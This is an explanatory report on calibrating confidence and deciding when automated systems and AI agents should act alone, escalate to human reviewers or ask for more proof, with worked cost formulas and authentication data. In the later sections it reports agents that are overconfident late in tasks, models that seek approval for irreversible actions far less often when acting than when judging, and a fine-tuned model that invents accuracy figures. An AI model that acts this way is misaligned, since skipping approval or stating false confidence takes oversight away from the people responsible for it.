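A calibrated probability of 50% can reflect conflicting evidence or almost no evidence. Statisticians make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with more data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two call for different responses. If a customer's request is ambiguous, the system should ask what the customer meant. If the system lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or pass the case on.

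One way to separate the two is to train several models and see whether they agree:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

Suppose two models each give a request a 50% chance of being genuine. The total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average prediction, is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the individual predictions. If one model instead gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each prediction has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, which more training data might resolve. With a single model there is no disagreement to measure, so this calculation would count all of its uncertainty as aleatoric (irreducible with more data), even the part caused by a lack of training data.

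The boundary also depends on what the system can do next. An unreliable device database adds noise to one lookup, but the system may be able to remove that noise by repeating the query.

An unfamiliar case can still receive a confident score, because a fitted curve returns a probability for any input. In Platt scaling, the probability moves closer to 0 or 1 as a score moves further outside the range of the held-out sample, even though the engineer has no outcomes there to support it. Encoding can cause the same problem. Wiefling and colleagues tried general methods for detecting unusual logins using Telenor's data, and had to put every new browser into one "unknown" category. That category was numerically close to the familiar browsers, and the methods gave inaccurate results. A service could guard against this by counting the past cases that resemble each new one and treating a very low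 count as missing evidence.

### How sure a language model is

A service might ask a language model to read a customer's messages and account history and decide whether to allow a reset. The simplest measure of the model's certainty is the confidence it states when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this number is generated text like any other, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The paper cites evidence that stated confidence is systematically too high and becomes less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data.

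A model's internal activity may nevertheless be a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from this activity and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method made calibration four to seven times better. A company that can reach a model only through a vendor's interface usually can't use it.

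Token probabilities are the model's probabilities for each possible next word or piece of a word. A designer can require a one-word answer, "grant" or "refuse", and read the probability of each. Longer answers are harder to interpret because the model spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same decision.

A designer can also ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree in meaning. Doing this at every step of a 20-step task takes 200 answers instead of 20. Repeating the whole task may be impossible if it involves sending messages or changing records. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent, and a forged document that misleads it once may mislead it all ten times.

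An engineer can turn any of these measures into a probability with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, given enough past decisions with known outcomes.

### Confidence over many steps

An AI agent may check a device record, search old messages and contact the customer before it decides. If each of 20 steps had a 95% chance of success and the steps were independent, all 20 would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But steps are rarely independent, since an early mistake can affect every later step.

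Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how misleading it can be to multiply an agent's confidence in each step. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly gives each a confidence of 50%. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if a single toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, which separate confidence figures don't provide.

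They then measured how agents' confidence changed during two real tasks. In the first, agents had up to six steps to search for information and answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. In the second, agents had up to 50 steps to complete chores in each of 134 games in ALFWorld, a simulated household. At each step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The table compares those estimates with the success rate of the runs that reached the same point.

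| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early steps: stated minus actual | Late steps: stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 300 | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 300 | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 512 | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 416 | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

Every agent was far too confident late in its runs. Successful runs tend to finish early, so those still going near the limit are mostly failures, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough. Gemini's figure for this late stage is uncertain because it rests on only 13 observations. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen on the same questions but worse calibrated, so a designer can't assume that a more capable model will have more reliable confidence. Gemini was the only frontier model of the four,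 and it was not tested on the longer household task.

Another test measured how well the agents' estimates separated successes from failures, by counting how often an observation from a successful run had a higher estimate than one from a failed run. Guessing would give 50%. On the household tasks, Qwen's estimates scored 53% and Llama's 29%. A simple formula that used only the number of steps taken scored 76% on Qwen's runs and 77% on Llama's. On the questions, the step count was much less useful, and Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than it did.

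In the household, both agents on average underestimated how likely their individual steps were to be correct, but late in the run they overestimated their chance of finishing the task. They were still about 85% confident in the action that was their first mistake, which came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. The agents often undid the damage, but this used up their remaining steps, and no more than one in ten of these runs succeeded.

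Multiplying the steps' actual success rates also gave inaccurate estimates. For Qwen in the household, it implied a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without a setback, but the true figure was 62%. Successes tended to occur together, as in the first coin example.

Isotonic regression lowered the overall calibration error without fixing the underlying problem. On the questions, it cut Qwen's error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. For Llama on the household tasks, it brought the error almost to zero by giving nearly every observation the same estimate, about 11%. A service that uses such an agent should check calibration separately for early and late steps, and test whether the agent's confidence adds any information beyond the step count.

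Such checks need relatively few completed cases. On the question task, 25 runs with known outcomes were enough to improve on the agent's raw calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were almost always enough. Adding more runs did not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures.

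## Setting the point at which the system stops acting alone

Even when a system's probabilities are calibrated, its designer still has to choose how sure it must be before it acts without a person. That threshold depends on the resources a review takes, the harm a mistake does, and how often the reviewer would get the case right. A designer who just picks 95% is assuming a level of harm from mistakes without working out what that level is.

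### The cost of a review and the cost of a mistake

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. In the usual modern form, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. The system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a c of 0.2. The system chooses the first answer if its probability is above 80%, chooses the second if that probability is below 20%, and declines in between.

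For an automated decision, declining means escalating the case. If p is the probability that the system's decision is right, then:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of an error

cost of escalating = cost of a review

Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs 5 and an error costs 200 (invented figures). The confidence threshold for acting alone is then 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%. If the system is 97% sure, acting alone costs 6 on average, which is more than a review, so the decision should be reviewed. At 98%, acting alone costs 4 on average, so the system should go ahead.

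The service's estimates have to be accurate around the 97.5% threshold. Distinguishing 98% from 99.9% is unnecessary because the service acts in both cases. Accuracy near the threshold is hard to confirm. Even if engineers establish the truth about 1,000 requests with estimates in that range, chance alone could shift the observed share of correct decisions by about a percentage point in either direction. A one-point shift changes the expected cost of acting by 2, a large amount when a review costs 5.

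*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold, and that a larger bias costs more. If the system overstates every probability by two points, it will act on decisions that are really 95.5% likely to be right, where the expected loss is 9. If it understates them by two points, it will escalate decisions that are 99.4% likely to be right, and the service will pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1.2. Most requests to an ordinary service are genuine and easy, so even a slight understatement could send a great many of them to reviewers.

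### When the reviewer can be wrong

The 97.5% threshold assumes that a review always ends in the right decision. If the reviewer is right with probability h, some mistakes remain after the review:

cost of escalating = cost of a review + (1 − h) × cost of an error

The system should then act when:

p > h − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 92.5%. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for the same two penalties, one when the expert is wrong and one for asking, and the penalty for asking can vary by case. Chow's rule also works when the penalty for declining varies by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Replacing c with the full penalty for using an imperfect reviewer gives the formula above.

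If the reviewer is less accurate, the system can act alone when it is less sure, because a review is more likely to end in a mistake. For example, if the system is 93% sure, the expected loss is 14 from acting alone and 15 from a review (5 for the reviewer's time and 10 for the reviewer's mistakes). Both losses are high, so the service should look for a better option, such as training reviewers more or asking the requester for more proof.

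The value of h must be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that reach them. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time overall might be right only 90% of the time on ambiguous requests. Setting h to 99% gives a threshold of 96.5%, and setting it to 90% gives 87.5%. A service that uses the higher threshold will escalate a decision that is 92% likely to be right to someone who has only a 90% chance of getting it right, so it pays for a review that makes a correct decision less likely.

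### Separate thresholds for grants and refusals

A single threshold for "the decision is right" works only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. In a password reset, they usually don't. Suppose a false accept costs 200, a false refusal costs 40 and a review by a perfect reviewer costs 5. If q is the probability that the requester is the owner, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | When it is cheapest |
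|---|---|---|
| Grant | (1 − q) × 200 | q above 97.5% |
| Refuse | q × 40 | q below 12.5% |
| Escalate | 5 | q between 12.5% and 97.5% |

If a false refusal also cost 200, the system should refuse by itself only when q was below 2.5%. Treating lockouts as less serious therefore means the system turns away more people without a human looking at their case.

If the service puts the cost of a lockout at only 4, human review is never worthwhile, because refusing everyone would cost less. The system would grant requests above about 98% and refuse the rest. The owner bears most of the cost of a lockout, so a company that counts only its own losses could easily end up with no human review.

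Designers may weight one kind of error against another without noticing. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) studied bank account applications. They started from a common kind of target, to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting 5% of legitimate applicants. They calculated that this target treats one missed fraud as equal to about 18 wrongly rejected customers. A bank should adopt the target only if it would openly accept that ratio.

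A review can also cost more when the request is genuine, because the owner loses time waiting, while a thief's wait costs the service nothing. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the two thresholds that account for this difference. If the owner's wait adds 4 to the cost of reviewing a genuine request, the threshold for granting falls from 97.5% to about 95.6%, and the threshold for refusing rises from 12.5% to about 13.9%. The system then grants and refuses slightly more requests without review.

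Errors in the probabilities are another reason to use separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a different threshold for each class. For example, a service whose estimates are too high only for likely owners could raise the threshold for granting without changing the other. If the service has enough confirmed cases, correcting the estimates would be better.

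A designer may not know how much harm an error would cause. The same lockout might inconvenience one owner for an afternoon and deprive another of a week's income. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the problem by limiting how often the system may decline to decide. This limit is easier to specify, because a manager usually knows how many cases the staff can review. But the harm from errors still matters, since someone must decide which cases deserve those reviews.

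### Too few reviewers

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer is always available when a review is worthwhile. Suppose the costs in the table justify 5,000 reviews a day but the staff can do only 1,000. The service can raise the cost it assigns to a review until only 1,000 cases qualify. If that assigned cost is 20, the system grants above 90%, refuses below 50% and escalates the rest. The assigned cost is then 15 above the real cost of a review. That difference is what one more review a day would save, which helps a manager decide whether to hire.

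A fixed threshold can't adjust when a queue grows during the day. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a bank cannot reverse a completed payment. The simulated system can pass a payment, block it or hold it for an analyst. A held payment goes through if no analyst reaches it within 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night.

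The researchers compared a fixed-threshold rule with a queue-aware rule, which held fewer payments as the queue grew. When they halved the team from six analysts to three, 77% of the payments held under the fixed rule went through unreviewed, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. The queue-aware rule also stopped 40% of the money at the victim's own payment, compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

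With six analysts, victims lost a total of 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. The fixed rule had an advantage because it blocked the most suspicious payments without review, which the queue-aware rule never did. With three analysts, victims lost about 32% under both rules, partly because the fixed rule stopped more of the money later, as thieves moved it between accounts. Those later stops depended on every bank using the same rule, so a single bank should not count on them. The simulation did not include a rule that both blocked payments and adjusted to the queue, which would be the natural design to try.

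Under the fixed rule, scheduling analysts to match when payments arrived cut the share of held payments that expired from 52% to 2%, with the same total staff hours. A service should probably try this before it lowers its standards for letting the system act alone.

Designers also have to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. On Pix, payments that an overloaded team doesn't get to are approved after a delay. A password-reset service can keep requests waiting until someone reviews them, but account owners are then locked out when the team is overloaded.

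Automatic blocking depends heavily on accurate scores. When Zeimarani and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the scores, many payments received the maximum score and the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones. At that level of noise, doing nothing would have caused less harm than any of the rules. A service should check how many cases share its highest scores before letting the system block them all.

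### When a language model decides whether to escalate

An AI agent that handles support requests can decide for itself whether to act or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions. The four main datasets covered whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher.

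Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case, predicted the human decision, and explained its prediction in one sentence. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. Most cases came with a statement about how well a simple rule predicted the outcome, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers compare how often a model escalated at different levels of accuracy.

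They fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows when that threshold would be correct, according to the cost formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Correct if an error costs this many times as much as a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
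| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. The line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. Nobody had told the models what errors or reviews cost in these runs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without changing its instructions. Neither model would suit the password-reset example, in which an error costs 40 times as much as a review. Caution did not vary consistently with model size, since the larger GPT model was less cautious than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen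 model was more cautious.

The researchers then removed the accuracy statements and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the inferred estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but under individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These inferences are indirect, and they assume that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without the accuracy statements.

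Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting alone. They also varied how much the models could reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
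| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost information and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it had both. With reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate, but it escalated less often and so acted on too many doubtful cases. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one case in eight, although the calculation needs one multiplication.

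Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, nearly eliminated these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the statement, calculate the error rate and multiply it by the cost ratio. The model then chose correctly close to 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over six cost ratios, and at some of them an invented figure does no harm. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and the model escalates whether it invents 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4, where the figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, which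 might be no better than always making the same choice.

Training had therefore taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate one. The service has to supply that figure from past cases with known outcomes. Ordinary code can then compare the figure with the costs, so there is little reason to leave the choice to the language model.

The experiment was also simpler than most real decisions. Each case had two possible answers, and every error carried the same penalty. A reset system has to treat false accepts and false refusals differently, and it can ask for more proof as well as act or escalate. The researchers treated the recorded human decision as correct, so escalating always led to the right answer. With a fallible reviewer, a model that escalates most cases would look worse than it did. None of the eight models is a current frontier model, and newer ones may handle penalties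 better.

### Learning to defer

A reviewer is rarely equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer takes this into account by training a router, the component that chooses who decides, to estimate how likely both the system and the person are to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if reviews are free and all errors cost the same, the best rule is to pass a case to the person when:

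P(person is right | evidence) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | evidence)

If a review takes time or money, the person's advantage in accuracy over the system must be large enough to justify it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a model that can defer to another. The gain from deferring depends on the difference between the two models' chances of being right, and the first model's confidence estimates only one of them.

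The invented figures below show why sending people the most uncertain cases can waste their time.

| Request | System right | Reviewer right | Gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone abroad, and the reviewer can call the owner's employer | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| Familiar signals that a thief may have copied | 70% | 70% | None |
| Business account with several authorised users | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

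Suppose there are 100 requests of each of the three kinds and the staff can review 200. Escalating the most uncertain cases sends reviewers the possible copies and the new phones, and about 43 of the 300 decisions will be wrong. Learning to defer sends them the new phones and the business accounts, and about 35 will be wrong. The possible copies stay with the system because the reviewer sees the same evidence and can do no better, so those requests need a different kind of proof. If the reviewer were equally reliable on all three kinds of request, both methods would escalate the same requests.

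A simple confidence rule can be more accurate than leaving the choice to people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 20 students ten visual puzzles each, along with an AI system's answer and its probability for every option. The AI was right on six of the ten, and the students got 60.5% right. The researchers calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. The rule would have kept 95% of the AI's correct answers, compared with the 76% that students accepted, but it would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the students did.

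That comparison is small, and the researchers made it after the fact using the same students' answers. In a separate test with law-school admission questions, a different AI model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a confidence rule would have let those mistakes through.

### Training the router

A designer could train one model to make decisions and another to predict when the expert is right, then compare their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the decision model can only learn a straight-line rule. Trained alone, the model fits both groups badly. If it is trained together with the router that assigns cases, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their method adds "defer" to the model's answers and rewards it during training on cases that the expert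 got right.

Alves and colleagues object that this makes the system depend on having reviewers available. It performs worst on the cases it would normally pass on, so if staff are ill or the queue is full, it has to decide cases it never properly learned to handle. This is a serious objection for a service that runs all night with a small team. Such a service should probably train the system on every kind of case, even if that somewhat reduces accuracy when the whole team is present.

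*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when there are several reviewers, the best choice for a single case is the reviewer or system most likely to be right. Applying this rule to every case could send all the work to one outstanding analyst. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that such an analyst should get only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to make mistakes.

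Alves and colleagues built a method that does this for a whole batch at once. One model estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each case, and a solver then finds the best set of assignments within everyone's workload. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most companies have. In tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The tests fixed roughly equal workloads for the system and each analyst, so they measure the benefit of better assignments but provide little evidence about how many cases to escalate.

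All these methods require data on how past cases turned out, but a service often never learns the outcomes of requests it refused. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that this gap also affects estimates of the reviewer's performance. A reviewer who refuses too often can therefore look better than they are.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting the system act alone only in score ranges where recent random audits support it, with analysts keeping all other cases. A high probability is not enough if nobody has recently checked how cases with that score turned out. This protects the service against outdated estimates, but it requires enough analysts to handle every range that lacks evidence.

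Reviewers' accuracy can change during a single shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained routers, which assign each case to the system or a person, using how far into a session the person was and whether their recent answers had been right. They tested the routers on a photograph-sorting task with simulated people whose accuracy changed as that of three real annotators had. The combined accuracy of person and system rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

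Most of the improvement came from giving the router the time. Removing all information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information became more useful when a reviewer's accuracy fell unexpectedly, but the router receives it only for cases it escalates. A router that stops escalating to a tired reviewer may therefore not detect when the reviewer has recovered.

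A service that follows this method will automate more when its staff are tired. In the earlier example, a fall in the reviewer's accuracy from 95% to 90% lowers the threshold for acting alone from 92.5% to 87.5%. This is the cheapest choice at that moment, but customers get worse decisions at the end of a shift. Giving the reviewer a break may be better than adjusting the threshold.

### What the router cannot see

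Nalisnick and colleagues show that as a reviewer becomes more skilled in particular kinds of case, a router has to make finer distinctions to find the cases the reviewer would handle better than the system. At the extreme, the router would need to contain so much of the reviewer's knowledge that the service could use the router to decide the cases without the reviewer. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the router the system's probabilities as an input, which many designs leave out.

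The router may lack some of the reviewer's knowledge. Suppose the system is right on 90% of one kind of request. The reviewer can reach the owner by phone in half of these cases, and is right 99% of the time in that half and 75% of the time in the other. If the router has no data on which owners will answer, it can use only the reviewer's average accuracy of 87%, so it leaves every case to the system and ten decisions in 100 are wrong. A router with that data would escalate the cases where the owner can be reached, which would cut the errors to between five and six in 100.

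According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this gap disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the system or the person would do better. Their proof assumes that both are calibrated in some sense, and they did not test the result on working reviewers.

They suggest that combining the two judgements may suit such cases better than choosing between them, because the person's answer adds information the system could not observe. But this requires a person to answer every case, so those requests would no longer be automated. Combining judgements is more practical for cases the service has already escalated.

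An easier remedy is to give the router some of the hidden information. The service could record whether it has a confirmed phone number for the owner and how often calls to that number have succeeded. The router could then escalate the requests that a call is likely to settle.

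## Asking for more proof before calling a person

Calling the owner's confirmed phone number helps because it provides evidence that the device, location and timing signals don't. A service can often get such evidence without a reviewer by sending a code to the phone or asking for a security key. These checks take seconds and cost little, so a system should consider them before escalating a case.

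### The cost of four actions

Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, extend the choice between accepting and refusing to include a check. Their model starts from p, the calibrated probability that the requester is an impostor, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. It uses a single success rate, r, for the check:

cost of checking = cost of the check + p(1 − r) × cost of a false accept + (1 − p)(1 − r) × cost of a false refusal

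A designer needs two error rates for each check, one for impostors who pass and one for owners who fail. A single accuracy rate would imply that a check that stops 90% of impostors also passes exactly 90% of owners, which is rarely true of real checks. With two rates, the same formula also covers human review, which has its own price and error rates.

Suppose a false accept costs 2,000 and a false refusal costs 200. (All these figures are invented.) A check costs 2, passes 10% of impostors and fails 5% of owners. A review costs 15, and the reviewer approves 5% of impostors and refuses 2% of owners. The expected costs are:

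accept = 2,000p

check = 2 + (0.10 × 2,000)p + (0.05 × 200)(1 − p) = 12 + 190p

review = 15 + (0.05 × 2,000)p + (0.02 × 200)(1 − p) = 19 + 96p

refuse = 200(1 − p)

| Chance of an impostor | Accept | Check | Review | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 199.8 | Accept |
| 2% | 40.0 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 196.0 | Check |
| 30% | 600.0 | 69.0 | 47.8 | 140.0 | Review |
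| 90% | 1,800.0 | 183.0 | 105.4 | 20.0 | Refuse |

At an impostor rate of 2%, the total of 15.8 consists of 2 for the check, 4 for impostors who pass it (0.02 × 0.10 × 2,000) and 9.8 for owners who fail it (0.98 × 0.05 × 200).

The cheapest action changes from accepting to checking at 0.66%, from checking to reviewing at 7.4%, and from reviewing to refusing at 61%. Without the check, reviews would start at 1.0%, so the check spares reviewers every request between 1.0% and 7.4%. Those requests could be most of the queue at a service where doubtful requests are usually only slightly suspicious.

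A single success rate of 90% would have raised the cost of checking at 2% to 25.6 and sent that request to a reviewer. Khadka and Das suggest estimating the rate from past login records, but those records mostly show how often owners pass, and they include undetected thieves as successes. The service therefore has to estimate the rate for impostors separately, from confirmed thefts or staged attacks. The model's designers have not yet tried it on real transactions.

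### What another piece of evidence is worth

The table treats the check as the last step, so the service accepts everyone who passes and refuses everyone who fails. If 2% of requests come from impostors, then 1,000 requests include 20 from impostors and 980 from owners. Of these, 18 impostors and 49 owners fail the check, so nearly three quarters of the people refused are owners. Sending everyone who fails to a reviewer instead cuts the expected cost from 15.8 to 9.0.

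The general measure is the value of information:

gross value = lowest expected cost now − expected lowest cost once the result is known

The check is worthwhile if its gross value exceeds its cost. Khadka and Das's formula already subtracts the cost, but the rule in their diagram then requires the remainder to exceed the cost, which counts the cost twice. The next table uses the gross value and subtracts the cost of 2 once.

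| Chance of an impostor | Lowest cost without the check | Expected cost after its result | Gross value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Accept without checking |
| 2% | 20.9 | 7.0 | 13.9 | Check; accept passes, review failures |
| 30% | 47.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 | Check; review passes, refuse failures |
| 90% | 20.0 | 13.2 | 6.8 | Check; review passes, refuse failures |

Immediate review at 30% and immediate refusal at 90% have the lowest costs of any single action, but doing a low-cost check first reduces the total cost in both cases. Counting the cost of the check twice would not change any of these plans. But if the check cost 4, it would still save 2.8 at 90% after subtracting that cost once, and counting the cost again would rule the check out because 2.8 is less than 4.

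These savings depend on the assumption that impostors who pass the check fool the reviewer no more often than other impostors do. That assumption may be false, because a thief holding the owner's phone can type in the code and then answer the reviewer's call.

### What each kind of proof stops

The most detailed public measurements come from Google. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) matched known hijacking attempts in 2018 with the challenges Google had set. The attempts came from automated bots, from phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into fake pages, and from attackers who targeted particular people. The paper also measured the results of 1.2 million challenges set for legitimate users. The table shows how often each challenge stopped an attacker, and how often owners passed it when recovering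 an account from a familiar device or network.

| Proof requested | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Owners who passed during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100%, from few cases | Both of two | Not measured |
| Prompt on a registered phone | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| SMS code | 96% | 76% | 42% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 92% | Too few cases | 22% |
| Answer to a security question | 93% | Too few cases | 22% |
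| Phone number on file | 26% | 50% | 61% |

Owners passed most often when they only had to state a phone number, but phishers had usually already got the number from the victim. Security questions stopped phishers largely because victims had forgotten the answers and so couldn't reveal them. Only 38% of owners who attempted a security question during recovery got it right.

The phone prompt probably did better than SMS because it shows the device and location of the login attempt, so an owner can notice that something is wrong. An SMS contains only a code, which a victim may type into the phisher's page. A security key checks the website's address before it responds, so a fake page gets nothing useful. Passkeys give the same protection using a phone or computer instead of a separate key. An owner who loses the phone may also lose the passkey, unless it is synced to other devices through an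 account. If it is synced, a thief who takes over that account may get the passkey.

The last column overstates how many owners a check locks out, because it counts everyone who skipped the challenge or gave up on that attempt. More than 97% of users challenged at login got into their accounts within a short time. If the service permanently refused the 45% of owners who didn't pass the phone prompt, the cost formula would give 94.2 for checking at 2%, far more than for a review. If only 3% of owners ended up locked out, it would give 11.9. Designers should therefore measure how many owners never get back in. They should also count attackers' repeated attempts, since the successful targeted attacks involved up to nine challenges.

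Many account owners can't immediately provide the required proof. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019) cites a Google experiment in which 38% of challenged users did not have access to their phone and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address.

Emailed codes were the standard challenge when *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) was published, but NIST's current guidelines do not allow login codes to be sent by email. They classify codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", which means a service that uses them must also offer an alternative.

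Google's study did not cover document or face checks, which can help an owner who has lost every registered device. Generative AI has since made both much cheaper to forge. A thief can hold a fake image up to the camera or feed a synthetic video into the app in place of the camera's picture, and a test that catches the first trick may miss the second. A service that buys such a check should ask the vendor how often each kind of attack succeeds and how often genuine customers fail, because one overall accuracy figure would have the same flaw as the single success rate.

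### Proof the attacker does not already hold

How often impostors pass a check depends on what they have already stolen. Suppose a service emails a reset link and then, because the request looks doubtful, emails a code to the same inbox. A thief who controls the inbox passes both checks, so the second email adds almost no protection. If half the impostors control the inbox and always pass, and the rest pass 10% of the time, 55% pass overall. Checking at 2% would then cost 33.8, compared with 20.9 for a review.

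A backup email account can have the same weakness as the account it protects. Phishers in Google's study passed the backup-email challenge 8% of the time, twice their rate for SMS codes. Doerfler and colleagues think some of the phishers had already broken into the backup accounts.

A thief can also look for the weakest proof a service accepts. To block this, Google picked the strongest challenge that the owner should be able to meet and did not let anyone who failed it switch to a weaker one. An owner without their phone might then have to wait until they were back on a trusted device or network. For sensitive actions in its Workspace products, Google tells users who fail a challenge to try again from their usual device or location. It shows a separate notice to some users who have recently added a device or security key. A service should treat such additions as cautiously as a new recovery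 email.

If no independent proof is available, the service can still grant restricted access or call a reviewer.

### When an AI agent should ask

An AI agent can get more evidence by asking its user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs to know which one the user meant, while an agent about to delete a file permanently may need approval even when it knows exactly which file to delete.

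Ten models first judged whether an agent should take a proposed action, then carried out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools. When judging, they were less likely to approve an action if it was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. But all ten paused to ask less often when they did the work themselves. One model asked in 4.2% of cases, compared with 47.5% when it was judging. A company therefore can't use a model's judgments to predict how often it will ask when it acts as an agent.

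Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy stated what required approval, the three models tested on it decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Deciding without rules is hard partly because people disagree too, and the study's three human judges were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives an example of such a rule, under which the model should involve a person only when an action is materially risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse. If a company already knows which tools have irreversible effects, it can also enforce approval with a fixed check.

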